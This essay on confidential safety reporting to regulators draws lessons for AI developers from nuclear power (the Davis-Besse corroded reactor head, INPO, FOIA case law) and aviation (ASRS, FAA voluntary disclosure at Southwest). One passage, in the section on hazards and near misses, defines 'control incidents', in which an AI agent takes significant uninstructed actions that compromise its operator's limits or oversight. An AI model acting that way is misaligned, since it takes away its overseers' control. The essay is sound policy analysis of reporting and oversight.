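# Confidential Safety Reporting Between Developers and Regulators: Lessons from Regulated Industries for AI

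## What a confidential safety channel is made of

In confidential safety reporting, a company that finds a danger in its own product or facility tells a public body about it, on terms that limit who else may learn of it. Nuclear operators, airlines, factories and software firms all do this in some form, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because the government offers leniency or secrecy in return. In the past few years, governments have begun to set up similar arrangements with developers of general-purpose AI, the large models that can write, program and carry out tasks in many fields.

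Confidential safety reporting exists because companies usually learn of dangers before regulators do. A company runs the tests, keeps the logs and employs the engineers. A regulator, a public body that can issue orders, inspect or penalise, has the authority to act but often does not know what there is to act on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "information deficit" of this kind between AI developers and governments. Its example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products run.

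When a company reports a safety problem, the regulator may fine it, customers may sue it, competitors may learn how its product works, and newspapers may carry the story before there is a fix. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for staying silent. Worry about trade secrets has a similar effect, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Companies also face an incentive problem that none of them can solve alone. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that the organisation that shares an incident bears the downsides, while everyone who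 learns from it benefits. A developer that expects its rivals to keep quiet has even less reason to go first, which is why *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) treats this as a collective action problem, in which each developer does better by holding back even though all would gain if all shared.

### Notices, data and joint action

A safety finding is evidence, from testing, monitoring or an accident, that a product or facility could cause serious harm. A channel is an agreed route for passing such findings between a company and a public body, with rules on what is shared, when, and how it may be used. Channels differ a great deal, but three elements recur, and a fault in an electric kettle can illustrate all three.

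A formal notice is a written communication with legal or procedural effect. For example, a manufacturer discovers that the switch in one of its kettles can overheat and writes to the consumer safety regulator. The letter starts a legal process with deadlines for a reply and perhaps a recall. The regulator can also send notices, for example by writing to every kettle maker to demand to know who uses the switch.

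Shared data means records, test results or incident reports that companies pool or open to a public body, beyond what they report in individual notices. Suppose five kettle makers each have too few warranty returns to see a pattern. If they put those returns into one database that the regulator can search, somebody may notice that the burnt-out kettles all contain a switch from the same supplier.

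Industry coordination is joint action by companies on a safety problem, usually through a common body that may also deal with the regulator. The kettle makers' trade association might agree on a test for the switch and send one engineer to explain it to the government. Antitrust law restricts what competing companies may agree on, and Wei and Heim list how that law applies to safety information among the questions policymakers would have to settle.

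### Hazards, near misses and harm

A company's reporting duties depend on how far a danger has developed. A hazard is a standing condition that could cause harm, such as a faulty switch in a kettle still on the shelf. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the switch melts but the owner happens to be in the kitchen and pulls the plug. Harm is the damage itself, such as a house fire caused by the switch.

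Near misses matter because they are so common. Wei and Heim (2026, conference version) cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI systems fail in similar proportions. Near misses are also easier to admit. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper on aviation, points out that the vast majority of incidents create no liability, so people usually don't face the legal threat that keeps them quiet after an accident.

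When airlines don't share near misses, another crew can make the same mistake with fatal results. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early in cloud while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. According to NASA's paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots told their company, which warned all its own pilots, but no method existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

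AI documents use terms such as "hazard" and "incident" inconsistently, so readers can easily misread them. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition or capability of a system. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI hazard" as an event or series of events that could plausibly lead to harm, which includes most near misses, and uses "incident" only once harm has occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement across laws and databases, only some of which count unrealised harm. US guidance of October 2026 calls for reports of both near misses and what it terms control incidents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a control incident, an agent's significant uninstructed actions compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

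The choice of definition matters especially for AI developers, because much of what they learn before releasing a model concerns hazards. For example, a test may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, though nobody has used it for one. If the duty to report began only when someone was hurt, the developer would not have to report that finding.

### Who knows the sender, and who has to report

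Anyone can read a public report and see who made it. The receiver of a confidential report knows who sent it but can share the sender's identity only within limits. If a report is anonymous, even the receiver doesn't know who sent it.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps a report confidential while analysts may need to question the reporter, then makes it anonymous. It takes reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, and the space agency NASA runs it. The form has a tear-off strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Johnson's *Incident Reporting Schemes* describes how NASA's staff can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then stamp it with the time and send it back as a receipt. They keep no copy of the strip unless the report concerns an accident or a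 crime.

Anonymity is harder to arrange for companies than for pilots. Wei and Heim note that it can make follow-up questions impossible, and those questions are often the only way to understand a technical failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends standard categories broad enough that each contains enough reports to keep any single entry from identifying its sender. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a description of an unusual failure may identify the developer even if the report doesn't name it. Most mandatory systems for companies in Wei and Heim's review appear to be open or confidential, although they add that researchers have written little about anonymity in company reporting.

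Reporting can be mandatory or voluntary. Mandates produce many reports. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, manufacturers acting under legal duties send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration. But companies interpret mandates narrowly. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Voluntary schemes can collect near misses and hazards that no statute names, if companies join. When the US railway regulator copied ASRS, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for statistics because, according to NASA's own paper, they are not a representative sample of what happens.

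Many schemes also offer non-punitive reporting, a promise that a reported error will go unpunished, or be punished less severely, within stated limits. The limits are usually firm. ASRS, for example, gives no protection for crimes, deliberate unsafe acts or accidents. Mandatory schemes can make this promise too. European aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* offers them as a model for the AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours a mix, with mandatory reporting for AI developers and voluntary reporting for the businesses and people who use their models.

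### The receiver and its powers

The FAA had NASA run ASRS because it recognised that pilots would not trust a system controlled by the agency that could suspend their licences. The pilots' union had told the FAA that "you cannot be the recipient of the information," according to an account published by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

AI has its own version of this division. A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models but may have no power to issue orders or penalties. The American one, a centre within the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then became CAISI, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Wei and Heim see advantages in a receiver without powers. Reporters have less to fear from it,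 and it has less reason to discourage embarrassing reports than a regulator, which may prefer not to hear of failures that happened under its oversight. But such a body cannot make anyone fix a problem. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. An evaluator may have everything on that list except the authority. It then has to pass serious findings to a regulator, and the company will want to know in advance when it would do so.

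A receiver has eight broad responses open to it, and each makes its own demands.

| Response | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|
| Ask for more information | A way to contact the sender; legal power if the sender refuses |
| Inspect the product or site | Legal power, or the company's consent |
| Order a fix | Legal power over the product or facility |
| Warn other companies | Permission to pass the finding on, perhaps without the sender's name |
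| Write a rule | Rule-making power; without it, the body can only issue guidance |
| Penalise the company | Legal power, and no promise of leniency that covers the case |
| Publish the finding | Freedom from any duty of secrecy that covers it |
| Do nothing | No power at all |

The table includes doing nothing because it is a common and sometimes reasonable response. The receiver may judge the danger small or know that the company has already dealt with it. It may also lack staff or find the subject inconvenient. Several of the other responses conflict with each other. Wei and Heim distinguish systems that aim at learning from systems that aim at accountability. They found that few achieve both, because the prospect of a fine deters the candid reports that learning depends on.

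### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The main argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court proceedings. These were individuals describing their intentions, not companies, but their answers fit the reasons companies give for staying silent. Confidentiality also keeps dangerous details away from people who would misuse them. If a report explains exactly how to get round a model's safeguards, anyone who reads it could do so until the developer fixes the weakness.

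The case against confidentiality is that it can keep warnings from the people at risk and from those who oversee the regulator on their behalf. Wei and Heim point to manufacturers that kept product defects from the public by obtaining broad protective orders or confidential settlements in court. Those secrets arose in litigation rather than through reporting channels, but a confidential report can have the same result if the recipient does nothing with it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator is quietly investigating a report or ignoring it. Journalists cannot ask about a warning they have never heard of, and an injured customer may never learn that the company and the government both knew.

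Public-records laws largely determine what a regulator can keep confidential. They let people request documents that a government body holds, and the body must release them unless an exemption applies. In the United States, exemptions under the federal Freedom of Information Act include trade secrets and confidential commercial information, as well as material that a separate statute protects. Requesters don't have to give a reason, and may be reporters, competitors or lawyers preparing a lawsuit. An official can therefore keep a promise of confidentiality only if an exemption covers the material, and a company's lawyers will look for that exemption before they let an engineer send anything.

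A disclosure exemption has to be wide enough that companies will report, but not so wide that an agency can withhold evidence of its own inaction along with the company's secrets. Agencies cannot use the federal exemptions to withhold information from Congress, but a committee has to know that a report exists before it can ask for it. The exemptions also do not stop a judge from ordering the company to produce its own copy in court.

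A confidential channel can still share some of the information it receives. NASA removes the names from ASRS reports and then searches the database free of charge for anyone who asks. Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of how developers build their models, but that other participating developers and independent experts also receive information on risks and safeguards.

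### Five questions

Five questions bring out how a channel works, and they apply equally to a nuclear plant and an AI laboratory.

1. Who tells whom? The sender may be a company or one of its employees, and the receiver may be a regulator, an evaluator or an industry body.
2. What must the sender tell? The answer fixes whether hazards and near misses count or only harm, and how much technical detail the report needs.
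3. By when? The EU's AI Act, for example, allows between two and fifteen days depending on the harm. A short deadline usually means a thin first report with the causes to follow.
4. Under what protection? This covers secrecy, leniency, use in court and exemption from public-records laws.
5. What did the receiver do?

The seven dimensions of Wei and Heim's framework cover many of the same topics but don't include a deadline. The last question is often the hardest to answer because the secrecy that covers a report may also cover the response.

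## Nuclear plants: the corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States, keeps inspectors at each operating plant and can order a plant to shut down. But it depends on plant operators for much of its information. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, found that operators typically write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. Inspectors cannot follow up on all of them.

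Federal rules specify which events an operator must report directly to the NRC. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the operator must telephone within hours of an emergency or serious fault. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must send a written report within 60 days explaining the cause and the steps it is taking to prevent a repeat. Neither rule provides for leniency in return. 10 CFR 50.9 requires operators to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects.

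The NRC also sends formal notices to the operators. An information notice describes a problem and needs no reply. A generic letter or a bulletin requires a written answer, and the NRC uses bulletins for the more urgent problems. The NRC needs an order or a rule, rather than one of these notices, to make an operator inspect or repair anything.

| Route | Content | Timing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
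| Event notification, operator to NRC | Emergencies, unplanned shutdowns, badly degraded safety barriers | One, four or eight hours, depending on the event | The public |
| Written event report, operator to NRC | Causes, consequences and corrective steps | 60 days | The public |
| Bulletin, NRC to operators | A safety problem, with questions to answer | Varies; 30 days for the 2001 bulletin on cracking | The public, along with most answers |
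| Plant evaluation, industry institute to operator | Weaknesses in how the plant runs | About every two years | The institute and the operator; NRC staff on agreed terms |

### The industry's own inspectors

The institute in the last row is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Operators founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other plants, visit each site and write a frank evaluation that the public does not see. Wei and Heim found that one system rarely combines learning and accountability. In the nuclear industry, INPO roughly handles the learning and the NRC handles the accountability. Like NASA in aviation, INPO has no power to punish, but unlike NASA, it belongs to the companies it examines. AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does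 not inspect its members.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees explains why operators take its findings seriously. An accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so every company has a stake in how the worst operator performs. INPO grades the plants, and its president has presented the grades to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. A poor grade can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership.

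Peer pressure has limits, as Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC found control-room staff asleep on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. GAO described this in 2004 as the only such order the NRC had ever issued against an operating plant. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the plant's owner about its management, and the owner's top executives soon left.

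INPO shares some of what it learns with the NRC under a memorandum of agreement from the 1980s. It passes on analyses of plant events and gives the NRC access to operating data. NRC staff can also read the plant evaluations, but they normally do not keep copies or repeat the findings in public inspection reports. The NRC can therefore learn of a weakness from INPO, but it needs its own evidence before taking formal action.

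### Cracks at Oconee and the 2001 bulletin

Davis-Besse, on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, is a pressurised water reactor. Its core sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure, closed at the top by an 80-ton steel lid called the vessel head. Dozens of tubes called nozzles pass through the head and carry the drives that raise and lower the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks and stays wet.

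Engineers had known since the 1980s that the nozzles could crack. They worried little because the cracks ran lengthwise and would cause only a slow leak. A crack around the circumference was more dangerous, since the nozzle could snap off and let the cooling water escape. In early 2001 Duke Energy found such cracks at its Oconee plant in South Carolina. Boric acid deposits of less than a cubic inch had led its staff to nine leaking nozzles on one reactor, and in two of them a crack ran almost halfway round. Staff had already seen signs of these cracks in ultrasonic tests but had misread them as harmless.

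The industry answered jointly through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research consortium whose members include utilities, which gave the NRC an interim safety assessment on 18 May 2001. EPRI had calculated how much longer each plant would have to run at full power before its nozzles' cumulative exposure to heat matched that of Oconee's. It recommended visual inspections at plants that were within ten years of that point and had shutdowns scheduled for the autumn. The recommendation did not cover Davis-Besse because it had no shutdown planned until the following spring.

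The NRC sent EPRI questions and found the answers insufficient. It thought EPRI's ranking of plants by vulnerability had large uncertainties and no predictive value. Under an earlier ranking, an Arkansas reactor would have needed more than 15 more years at full power to become as vulnerable as the most vulnerable plant, but it had cracked by February 2001. The NRC still used EPRI's ranking to decide which plants needed attention first.

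On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), to the operators of all pressurised water reactors. They had 30 days to answer under oath. The NRC asked what inspections each plant had done in the past four years, what these had found, and whether anything had blocked the view of the bare metal. If the operator of a plant highly susceptible to cracking did not plan to inspect before 31 December, it had to explain why the plant would still meet the regulations.

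EPRI prepared a further report to support the utilities' answers, but only a reactor's owner could describe the condition of its head. Of the 12 reactors that had already developed cracks or were ranked close to Oconee, ten were due to be inspected by the end of the year. The owner of D.C. Cook unit 2, in Michigan, proposed mid-January, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had been shut down for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, proposed April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown that would begin on 31 March.

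FirstEnergy supported its request with inaccurate information about the reactor head. Investigators later concluded that 11 Davis-Besse employees had given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information (NRC, 2006). Thick old deposits on the head could hide a new leak and keep acid against the steel. Workers could reach the head only through small openings, and FirstEnergy had put off a modification to improve access for more than a decade, mainly because of cost. During the 2000 refuelling, workers left boric acid on the head because the restart schedule limited the time for cleaning, but FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that they had cleaned it.

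### The shutdown order that the NRC did not issue

NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and three of them had circumferential cracks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leakage at Davis-Besse were likely. The plant's licence conditions allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles. But NRC officials were in what GAO called a Catch-22, because they thought they could not enforce that condition without direct evidence, which they could get only by shutting the reactor down to look.

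Agency staff instead drafted an order on the ground that a hazardous condition might exist. The agency had no guidance for such a decision, so they used its guidance for changes to a plant's licence, which lists five safety principles. In mid-September they judged that Davis-Besse met only one of them. On 21 November they sent the commissioners a draft order that would have closed the plant by 31 December.

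At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling after an accident, and to shut down by 16 February 2002.

An NRC manager asked for a show of hands on whether to issue the order. Three technical reviewers, including Steven Long, a risk analyst at the agency, wanted to issue it. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, a memo to the commissioners, Long (2003) recalled that the managers, who outnumbered the reviewers in the room, were against it. Everyone did agree that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before 16 February. The NRC accepted the compromise within days but did not send FirstEnergy a written explanation until December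 2002, a year later.

### The cavity and the penalties

Davis-Besse shut down in mid-February. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor head and found three cracked nozzles. In early March they discovered a pineapple-sized cavity beside one of them. Acid had eaten through six inches of steel to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

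FirstEnergy gave the NRC information about the cavity between 6 and 10 March, according to NRC (2002). On 13 March the NRC issued a letter that barred a restart without its approval. It also sent inspectors, who concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. NRC staff then sent all pressurised water plants another bulletin, this time with questions about the condition of the whole pressure boundary (the vessel and other parts that hold the cooling water in).

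The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. In 2005 the NRC imposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million (NRC, 2007), less than 1% of that cost. In January 2006 it issued orders against four former employees, including the plant's technical services director, whom it barred from work under its licences (NRC, 2006). The same month, the Justice Department announced a deferred prosecution agreement under which FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary would pay $28 million and accept responsibility for false statements to the NRC.

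Another dispute over information began in March 2007, when NRC staff learned of a consultants' report, commissioned by FirstEnergy for an insurance claim, that gave a different timeline for the corrosion. NRC's *Demand for Information* (2007), dated 14 May, required FirstEnergy to explain what it had done after receiving the report. The NRC issued a formal order to the company in August. Giving an insurer and a regulator different accounts of an accident is a problem under any reporting system, but the NRC could at least invoke the company's legal duty to provide complete information.

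### Which part of the channel failed

FirstEnergy's answers misled the NRC, and the NRC failed to connect clues that its own staff had. After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage at Davis-Besse stayed at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, at least twice its earlier level. Inspectors did not pursue it because the limit was one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the head. The inspector did not remember them and told GAO that he would not have thought them significant.

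The 2001 bulletin did more good than its predecessors because it led to the inspection that exposed the cavity, although that inspection was seven weeks late. The NRC had sent a generic letter on boric acid corrosion in 1988 and another on nozzle cracking in 1997, but then did little to check whether operators carried out their plans. The regional inspector who oversaw the work on the head in 2000 told GAO that he did not know of the agency's notices on boric acid, although the NRC issued only about six bulletins and generic letters a year. An office that analysed operating experience across all plants might have made the connection, but the NRC had closed it in 1999. Bell, the agency's Inspector General, wrote in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004) that the NRC, in responding to his inquiry, had acknowledged an "institutional failure" over the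 2000 refuelling.

EPRI's ranking correctly placed Davis-Besse among the vulnerable plants, but its usefulness was limited because the industry studied cracks when the greater danger at this plant was corrosion around them. NRC staff also overlooked this danger. They expected any leak to leave dry crystals, which do not corrode steel, as leaks had done at the six sister reactors.

The decision rule is harder to judge. The Inspector General accused the NRC of demanding absolute proof of danger and of delaying the inspection largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense. Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected both charges on behalf of the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He pointed out that 31 December was a target, that the bulletin allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy did not justify one.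 The cracks were within the range that staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when it made the decision, and Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the delay by what workers found later. He conceded that staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

NRC (2004) added in its reply to GAO that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. That is a fair point about the cause, because the cavity had been growing for years, but the delay kept the plant running for seven more weeks with little more than the lining holding back the water. Preliminary NRC analysis suggested that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months beyond 16 February. Waiting until 31 March, FirstEnergy's original date, would have used up most of the shortest estimate.

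The NRC and GAO also disagreed about the risk calculation. The NRC estimated that the cracks would raise the chance of core damage by about 5.4 in 100,000 if the reactor ran for a year without inspection. Its guidance normally rules out increases above 1 in 100,000 per year, so GAO concluded the risk was too high. The NRC replied that the extra running time was only 47 days, or 0.13 of a year. Multiplying by that fraction gives about 0.7 in 100,000, and the NRC's own figure was 0.5, both of which are below the limit.

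This reasoning seemed illogical to Long because it counted the risk only from 1 January. The cracks had been just as dangerous during the 150 days between the bulletin and the end of the year. At the same annual rate, those days alone add about 2.2 in 100,000, more than twice the limit, so even the December date was too late by the NRC's own method. Staff had chosen that date for practical reasons, such as a shortage of inspection contractors.

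Long had a more basic objection to relying on the estimate. FirstEnergy's risk assessment had discounted the danger from nozzles near the centre of the head, so the calculation covered only 65 of the 69 nozzles. The four it left out included the one with a circumferential crack and the two with cavities beside them. The NRC was using the company's incomplete information to decide how urgently it needed better information. Long argued that an order to inspect should require less proof than a finding of violation, because the purpose of the order is to find out whether a violation exists.

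That seems the soundest criticism of the decision. The NRC disagreed, saying that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should decide the rest. But a regulator that needs proof of a fault before it can order an inspection for it will depend heavily on the company's honesty.

### INPO's reports and public-records law

Secrecy contributed little to the failure at Davis-Besse. The bulletin was public and FirstEnergy had to answer it, but nobody outside the plant could check what the company wrote about its reactor head. By contrast, the public cannot read INPO's reports. Those reports led to one of the main US court cases on whether a government agency can keep safety information confidential when a company provides it voluntarily.

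In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on events at nuclear plants. INPO had provided them voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, known as Exemption 4. Under a 1974 precedent, *National Parks v. Morton*, such information counted as confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain similar information in future or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm.

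In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept the 1974 test for information that the government compels companies to provide. It set an easier test for information provided voluntarily, under which an agency can withhold whatever the supplier would not customarily release to the public. INPO's reports met the easier test. The Critical Mass project warned that an agency and an industry could now agree to make reporting voluntary to keep it secret, even when the agency could demand the same information. The majority answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that gives the public the most information. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented.

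The Supreme Court widened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court rejected the requirement that disclosure be likely to cause substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is required.

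After *Argus Leader*, a compulsory safety report can get the broader protection once limited to volunteered information, provided that no other law makes the report public. The company has to treat the information as private in practice, and it would be wise to get the agency's assurance of privacy before sending anything. Even if a report qualifies, since 2016 the Act has allowed agencies to withhold it only if they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

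At the start of 2025, INPO and the NRC still shared information under their memorandum of agreement, and INPO's evaluations were still closed to the public. An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to revise its reactor inspection programme to remove unnecessary burdens. If the NRC inspects less as a result, it will depend more on operators' reports and on what INPO chooses to share.

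## Aviation: confidential reports and what the regulator did with them

The NRC misjudged Davis-Besse partly because FirstEnergy misled it about the reactor head. American aviation has tried for half a century to encourage candour by usually offering lighter treatment and some secrecy to pilots, air traffic controllers and airlines that report their own mistakes. The FAA has obtained a great deal of information this way, but two of its most serious failures came from neglecting information it already had.

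Its three main channels differ in who reports and what the reporter gets in return.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells whom | Individuals tell NASA | An airline tells the FAA | Airlines and the FAA pool data |
| What | Unsafe events and conditions | The airline's own violation of a safety rule | Flight data, employee reports, radar tracks |
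| By when | Within 10 days, to qualify for leniency | Immediately after discovery | Routinely, whether or not anything went wrong |
| Protection | Names removed; punishment waived | No civil penalty; confidential file | Secrecy under federal rules; members see combined results |
| What the receiver does | Warns others and publishes | Reviews the fix and closes the case | Looks for patterns |

### Reports to NASA

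ASRS, which NASA runs, began in 1976. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes how the system works in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Specialists first check each report for urgent hazards and immediately alert anyone who needs to know. Analysts then merge reports of the same event and add the result, without names, to a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA also sends notices to the authorities, holds monthly safety calls and publishes newsletters that the industry uses in training, but it depends on others to act on its warnings.

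Reporters get two kinds of protection. First, 14 CFR 91.25 bars the FAA from using an ASRS report in an enforcement case, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the same mistake in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the suspension or fine, as the law firm Shackelford explains in *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*.

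The waiver has strict conditions. According to NASA (2021), the pilot must file within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the event must not reveal a lack of competence. The waiver covers only the person named on the form's identification strip, though Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, reported that some pilots had tried to file for a colleague as well.

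AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports* notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. This probably tilts the database towards events in which the reporter might be in trouble and away from hazards that were nobody's fault. Even so, Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that does not regulate, and proposals for AI often use it as a model.

### Airlines that report themselves

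Under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that has broken a safety rule can avoid a civil penalty by telling the FAA and fixing the problem. In exchange, the FAA learns of violations it might never have found. Environmental regulators have offered factories the same bargain.

The Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, set out the conditions for airlines reporting their own violations in *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014). The airline must report as soon as it detects the violation and, with some exceptions, before the FAA hears of it from anyone else. The violation must be inadvertent and must not cast doubt on the airline's qualifications. The airline must stop the violation at once, then produce a plan that includes a lasting fix, a timetable and a self-audit to check that the fix works. FAA inspectors review the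 plan and monitor the fix before a senior manager closes the case. Since 2008, 98% of the main US passenger and cargo airlines had taken part in the program.

This went badly wrong at Southwest Airlines in 2007. An FAA directive required repeated inspections of certain Boeing 737s for fatigue cracks in the fuselage. In March, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed inspections on dozens of aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, but Southwest kept flying the aircraft. A year later, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty, saying that 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights before the disclosure and 1,451 in the nine days after it. Southwest found cracks in six of the aircraft. It settled the case for $7.5 million in 2009.

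The programme's conditions should have prevented those 1,451 flights, because an airline had to stop a violation immediately to qualify for leniency. The FAA proposed the penalty only after two of its inspectors had taken their concerns to Congress. The inspector general found in 2008 that the FAA had let the airline repeatedly disclose violations of mandatory safety directives without making sure it fixed the causes.

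The FAA then required senior managers to approve both the acceptance and the closure of each disclosure. Auditors who returned for the 2014 report found that the FAA still often could not show whether a fix had worked. They visited 10 airlines, interviewed 53 inspectors and reviewed 110 disclosures. In 77 of the disclosures, inspectors had recorded no details of any follow-up. Three airlines had done none of the required self-audits. At one major airline, a new inspector accepted three reports of flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Another airline missed a mandatory battery inspection and promised to upgrade its maintenance tracking system, but it never made the necessary changes and missed another inspection. Even after a second disclosure, the FAA's inspectors did not know that the fix was unfinished.

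Confidentiality made this follow-up harder. Inspectors told the auditors that they recorded their checks in other FAA databases. But to protect the airlines, the FAA prohibited any details in those databases that would identify a voluntary disclosure. As a result, neither the auditors nor the next inspector could trace a check back to the problem that had prompted it. Turnover made this worse because inspectors at eight of the ten FAA offices relied on memory to spot repeat violations.

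### Trust between inspectors and airlines

Russell Mills, a political scientist, and Dorit Reiss, a legal scholar, have studied the relationships behind these programmes. For his doctoral dissertation, Mills interviewed people who ran or used the programmes, including FAA staff in 2009 and 2010. Much of this research concerns the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which airline employees report safety problems under an agreement between the FAA, the airline and the union. Officials called it "our most valuable source of safety information," according to an extract in NLR's *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*.

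Confidential reports are valuable partly because they teach the FAA about the airline itself. Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, call benefits beyond the reported violation "secondary learning". For example, an inspector who sees how an airline finds and explains its errors also learns about its safety culture. An airline that reports nothing may also deserve a closer look.

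Trust makes these exchanges possible, but it depends on personal relationships. In *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries*, Mills and Reiss (2017) found that trust varied between FAA regions and often depended on the regulator's enforcement style. Using Southwest as their example, they also describe a "darker side of trust," in which regulators ignore warning signs from a company they have come to rely on.

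Mills concluded that disclosure programmes should complement inspections, not replace them. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, he said that airlines have no incentive to disclose without the threat of a fine. The FAA has since become more lenient. Its 2015 compliance policy extends the approach of the voluntary programmes to the whole industry because enforcement "can inhibit the open exchange of information," according to the FAA's *Compliance Program*. Both concerns are reasonable, and the right balance depends on whether inspectors can still recognise when a company is abusing the leniency.

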